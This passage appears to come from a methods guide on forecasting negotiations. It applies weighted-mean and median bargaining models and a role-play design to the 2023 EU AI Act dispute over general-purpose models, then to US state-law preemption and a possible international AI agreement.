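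Influence comes from the voting rules. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda 2024), a policy analysis of the Act that does not model the bargaining, explains that the EU's ordinary legislative procedure puts the Council and the Parliament on an equal footing, so each gets 100 points. The Council decides by qualified majority, which takes 55 percent of the member states with 65 percent of the EU's population, so one simple way to divide its points is by population. Rounded to the nearest ten, this gives Germany and France 20 each, Italy and Spain 10 each, and the other 23 states 40 together. Ten of those 40 points then go to Spain because it held the Council presidency, which writes the drafts. The Commission has no vote in either body, but it gets 30 points because it sits in the trilogues and had written the compromise text.

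The choice of salience scores relies most on judgment:

- France gets 0.9. It was still opposing tough rules when the ambassadors met on 1 December, while others were "somewhat more flexible", according to Table.Media's report of 4 December, *AI Act* (2023).
- Germany gets 0.7 and Italy 0.6. Both had signed the joint paper, but the companies named in the dispute were French and German.
- The Parliament gets 0.7. Its negotiators had walked out of a meeting over this issue, but it was only one of twelve on the agenda for the last trilogue.
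- The Commission gets 0.6, since it had stepped in with a text of its own.
- The presidency gets 0.5, because it probably cared more about reaching a deal before its term ended on 31 December than about the exact terms.
- The other states get 0.4, as there was little sign that most of them were fighting over the issue.

### The calculation

The table lists the parties in order of position. Each party's weight is its influence times its salience.

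| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight | Weight × position | Running total of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 20 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 360 | 18 |
| Germany | 20 | 20 | 0.7 | 14 | 280 | 32 |
| Italy | 20 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 120 | 38 |
| Commission | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 900 | 56 |
| Presidency (Spain) | 60 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 600 | 66 |
| Other states | 70 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 840 | 78 |
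| Parliament | 80 | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 5,600 | 148 |

The weighted mean is the sum of the sixth column divided by the total weight, or 8,700 / 148, which is about 59. The weighted median is the position at which the running total of the weights passes half of the total weight, or 74. The running total is 66 after the presidency and 78 after the other states, so the median is the other states' position, 70.

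On this scale, a forecast of 59 means a law much like the presidency's text, and 70 means something stricter. The weighted mean is probably the better choice for this dispute, because it works best when every party would lose a lot without a deal, and Kohn and van Neerven thought that failure would be a serious setback for everyone involved.

### Changing two doubtful inputs

The Parliament's salience and the position of Germany and Italy are especially uncertain inputs. Members of the Parliament may have cared more about police use of facial recognition, another open topic, than about general-purpose models. If Germany and Italy were ready to accept the presidency's text, their true position was 60, not 20. The table shows the forecasts for three values of the Parliament's salience and two positions for Germany and Italy.

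| Parliament's salience | Mean, Germany and Italy at 20 | Mean, Germany and Italy at 60 | Median, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 62 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 59 | 64 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 80 |

The mean ranges from 55 to 66, or from a law slightly weaker than the presidency's text to one slightly stricter, so the doubts about these inputs matter fairly little. The median ranges from 60 to 80 and changes only with how much the Parliament is assumed to have cared. When that is set to 0.9, the Parliament has more than half of the total weight, so the median is its own position. Moving Germany and Italy from 20 to 60 doesn't change the median, because both positions are at or below it.

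A third input, the influence of the three rebel states, may also be too low. Together they had about 47 percent of the EU's population, more than the 35 percent needed to block a law. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so they needed one more. Mangin, in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, reported that "several" states had opposed the presidency's plan, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published on 21 November, forecast no qualified majority without the three. Doubling their influence lowers the mean from 59 to 51 and the median from 70 to 50. The voting formula used in research on EU laws would give a more principled estimate of their influence, but it would not show whether a fourth state was willing to block the Act.

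### Scoring the outcome

The ambassadors approved a revised mandate for the presidency on 1 December, and the trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning, the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Disagreement over law enforcement rules then held up the talks, and the negotiators reached an overall deal on 8 December.

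Under the final Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against hacking. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the presidency's November text. Providers can still use a code of practice to show that they comply. They face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

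The Act is stricter than the text at 60, but it does not require independent audits, which a law at 80 would, so a score of 70 seems fair. The weighted mean misses that score by 11 points, and the weighted median matches it.

| Forecast | Value | Error if the outcome is 70 | Error if the outcome is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| The presidency's latest text | 60 | 10 | 0 |
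| Weighted mean | 59 | 11 | 1 |
| Always guessing 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Plain average of the seven parties | 46 | 24 | 14 |

The median's perfect score is very weak evidence of its accuracy, because the position of 70 for the other states was close to a guess. The last column shows that a judge who gave the code of practice more weight could reverse the ranking. The same problem arose in scoring the Paris climate agreement.

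The second row matters more, because a forecaster who simply predicted that the law would match the chair's latest draft would have done about as well as the weighted mean. This prediction should be a standard baseline for any negotiation where the chair writes the text. The chair has already spoken to all the parties, so the draft contains much of the information that a modeller tries to collect. But the baseline is useful only late in the talks, when there is a draft.

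The unweighted average did badly here, though it was as accurate as the weighted mean on the older EU laws. It did badly because the table counts France, Germany and Italy as three of the seven parties and 23 other states as one. An unweighted average therefore depends on whom the forecaster chooses to count as a party.

### What the calculation misses

The bargaining model starts with a fixed list of issues, and the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. A modeller in 2021 could therefore have forecast the other disputes over the Act fairly well and still missed the one that nearly stopped the Act from passing. Kohn and van Neerven trace how the rules got into the text. Later in 2021, the Slovenian presidency added an article that mostly exempted general-purpose models. The French presidency then introduced some duties for models that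 companies might use in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency proposed that such models should meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The Council unanimously adopted its position in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT came out, and the Parliament's article on foundation models followed in June 2023.

Some parties also changed their minds. After the trilogue on 24 October 2023, an agreement on the two-level plan seemed close. A forecast calculated then would have put nearly every party, and the law itself, at about 80, which is 10 points too strict. By mid-November, France, Germany and Italy had changed sides. The December forecast was about 11 points too lenient, so the newer information did not make it more accurate. A forecaster in October would have learned more from asking which governments had domestic AI companies to protect.

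The weighted mean also doesn't predict whether or when a law will pass. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, said that as he left the failed November meeting he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". Negotiators reached a deal four weeks later. Time pressure probably helped, since Spain's Council presidency ended in December, European elections were due in June 2024, and Kohn and van Neerven estimated that the deadline for an agreement was around February. According to Genna's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024), the dispute continued after the deal until the governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

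A forecast of the Act's text also gives little indication of how long that text will last. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Act in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The talks stalled for a time in 2026. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed looser rules for industrial AI, and the Parliament's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, warned that moving industrial AI products to separate laws would fragment the Act, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The two sides later reached an agreement, and the changes became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

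The Omnibus, the first reopening of the Act, postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems, in some cases to 2 December 2027, and added two new bans. According to a summary by Your AI Reference, it did not amend the core duties of general-purpose model providers, which this worked example covers. An article-by-article forecast made in 2023 would still have been wrong about the dates in other parts of the Act.

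The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The same text was therefore much weaker in practice in 2025 than it is now, a difference the scale above does not measure. A company preparing for the law would also need a forecast of enforcement, which depends on different parties and resources.

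The Omnibus would have been a good chance to test a bargaining model before the outcome was known. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains written comments on a draft, collected from 21 governments in early 2026, including their suggested wording. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to move at least part of the duty to teach staff about AI from companies to governments and the Commission, while Malta, Belgium, Spain and France wanted to leave it mainly with companies. A forecaster could have scored such positions in March and published a forecast months before the final text, without interviewing anyone. Forecasters could do the same the next time the Commission proposes to amend the Act.

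### A role-play of the same dispute

A role-play can estimate how likely the talks are to fail, which the weighted mean can't. Role-play works best with few parties, so the design has to simplify the trilogue. Six players per group would be enough, with two for the Parliament and one each for the presidency, France, Germany and the Commission. Italy can be left out because it signed the same paper as France and Germany. Those two can together stand for the blocking states, with a rule that the presidency may not accept a deal that both reject.

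Each player gets a page of background on the dispute and a shorter brief on the role. The briefs should use only what was public on 5 December 2023.

| Role | Goals and pressures in the brief |
|---|---|
| Parliament, first negotiator | Wants duties for all providers in the law; elections in six months; human rights groups are watching |
| Parliament, second negotiator | Wants binding tests for the most capable models; also needs concessions on police use of facial recognition |
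| Presidency | Wants a deal before its term ends in three weeks; has told the Parliament it can offer only codes |
| France | Fears that strict rules will hold back a promising national company; prefers a code of conduct |
| Germany | Signed the French paper; has a similar company at home but is open to a compromise |
| Commission | Wants its flagship law to pass; has a compromise text ready and can propose wording, but has no vote |

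Some of the pressures in the briefs come from lobbying at the time. In late November, Amnesty International's secretary general urged the three governments not to give in to industry, and six technology associations wrote to the negotiators about unclear definitions, according to Agence Europe. The organiser could add short versions of both appeals to the background page.

The AI Act is well known, so the organiser should disguise it. For example, the dispute could be about all-purpose gene-editing kits in an invented union of states, where two members have young companies trying to catch up with much larger foreign ones. People with experience of EU policy will recognise the case anyway and should not play.

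The session would start with 15 minutes in which the presidency, France and Germany agree on what to offer. All six players would then negotiate for an hour, with a break halfway for each side to talk alone. At the end, every player marks what the group decided:

1. No agreement; the talks pass to the next presidency.
2. A code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches.
3. Documentation duties for all companies, with codes for everything else.
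4. Documentation duties for all companies, and binding risk duties for the most powerful products.
5. Binding risk duties for all companies.

The fourth option is what happened. Random guessing would pick it 20 percent of the time. To keep hindsight out, someone who has not followed the Act should write the briefs and the list of options from the November documents. The options should appear in a different order on each form.

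Twenty groups would give a noticeably better estimate than the usual ten, but would take 120 players and perhaps two weeks of organising. The estimate would still be imprecise. If 14 of 20 groups chose the fourth option, the share among a very large number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent.

The organiser could use the extra groups to test the effect of the deadline. The presidency's term would end in three weeks for ten groups and in six months for the other ten. If nine groups reached a deal with the short deadline and five with the long one, the difference would suggest that deadlines matter, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.14). About 20 groups in each version would make the same percentage gap convincing.

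### Will federal law override state AI laws?

Forecasting whether Congress will bar American states from setting their own rules for AI developers calls for different methods from forecasting whether governments will conclude an international agreement on AI.

A forecaster should split the American question in two. The first part is the chance that Congress passes any broad AI law by a given date, say the end of 2028. The best starting point is the low success rate of past AI bills, adjusted for how much support the current bills have. A panel of forecasters or a language model asked directly can make that adjustment, but bargaining models and role-plays have not been shown to do so.

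The second part is whether such a law, if it passes, would override state laws. This is close to an either/or question, and the weighted mean did worst on such questions. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. An average of the parties' positions would probably have forecast a shorter or weaker ban instead of its removal.

Structured analogies suit this part better. The forecaster asks perhaps ten people who have worked on federal laws to list earlier cases where Congress chose between a national floor and a national ceiling. For example, the 2003 federal spam law replaced most state laws on commercial email, while the federal health privacy rules left stricter state laws in place.

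A bargaining model becomes useful once there is a serious draft and the open question is how much states may still do. It would need a scale for state powers, from full freedom to no state rules, as well as the one for strictness. For both scales, the modeller would need the position and salience of the White House, the sponsors of each bill, the Senate negotiators, the large developers, and the governors and state attorneys general who would lose powers. These estimates would most likely come from interviews with congressional staff. Since the parties may trade concessions between the scales, the modeller should run the Exchange Model as well as the weighted mean and report any large difference.

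### Will there be an international agreement?

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that officials in Brussels have been looking at a global deal on AI since the US midterm elections. Until governments publish a draft text, a bargaining model has no issues to place on a scale. Any list of issues drawn up before then would probably miss some that matter, as a list for the AI Act would have in 2021.

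An expert survey is the best choice at this stage, as it was the most accurate method in Paris. It needs 30 to 40 people who follow the subject closely, including some from China. The questions should specify dates and ask about signing and substance separately. One could ask for the probability that, by the end of 2028, the United States and China will both sign a text requiring them to report serious AI incidents to each other. Another could ask whether any outside body would check that they do.

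If the United States and China begin direct talks, those talks would be small enough to role-play. Each country would have a team of three, including a negotiator and a representative of the armed forces. The third American player would speak for Congress, since the Senate has to approve any treaty, and the third Chinese player would speak for the Party leadership. The organiser would need briefs by people who know each government well, because student players can't guess what a Chinese negotiator is allowed to concede.

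Once a draft exists, a weighted mean of the governments' positions can forecast the content of each clause, with the survey as the baseline. The most important data would be what each major government expects to lose if there is no agreement. If a country that leads in AI is satisfied without one, the weighted mean will be too optimistic, as it was for climate finance in Paris.
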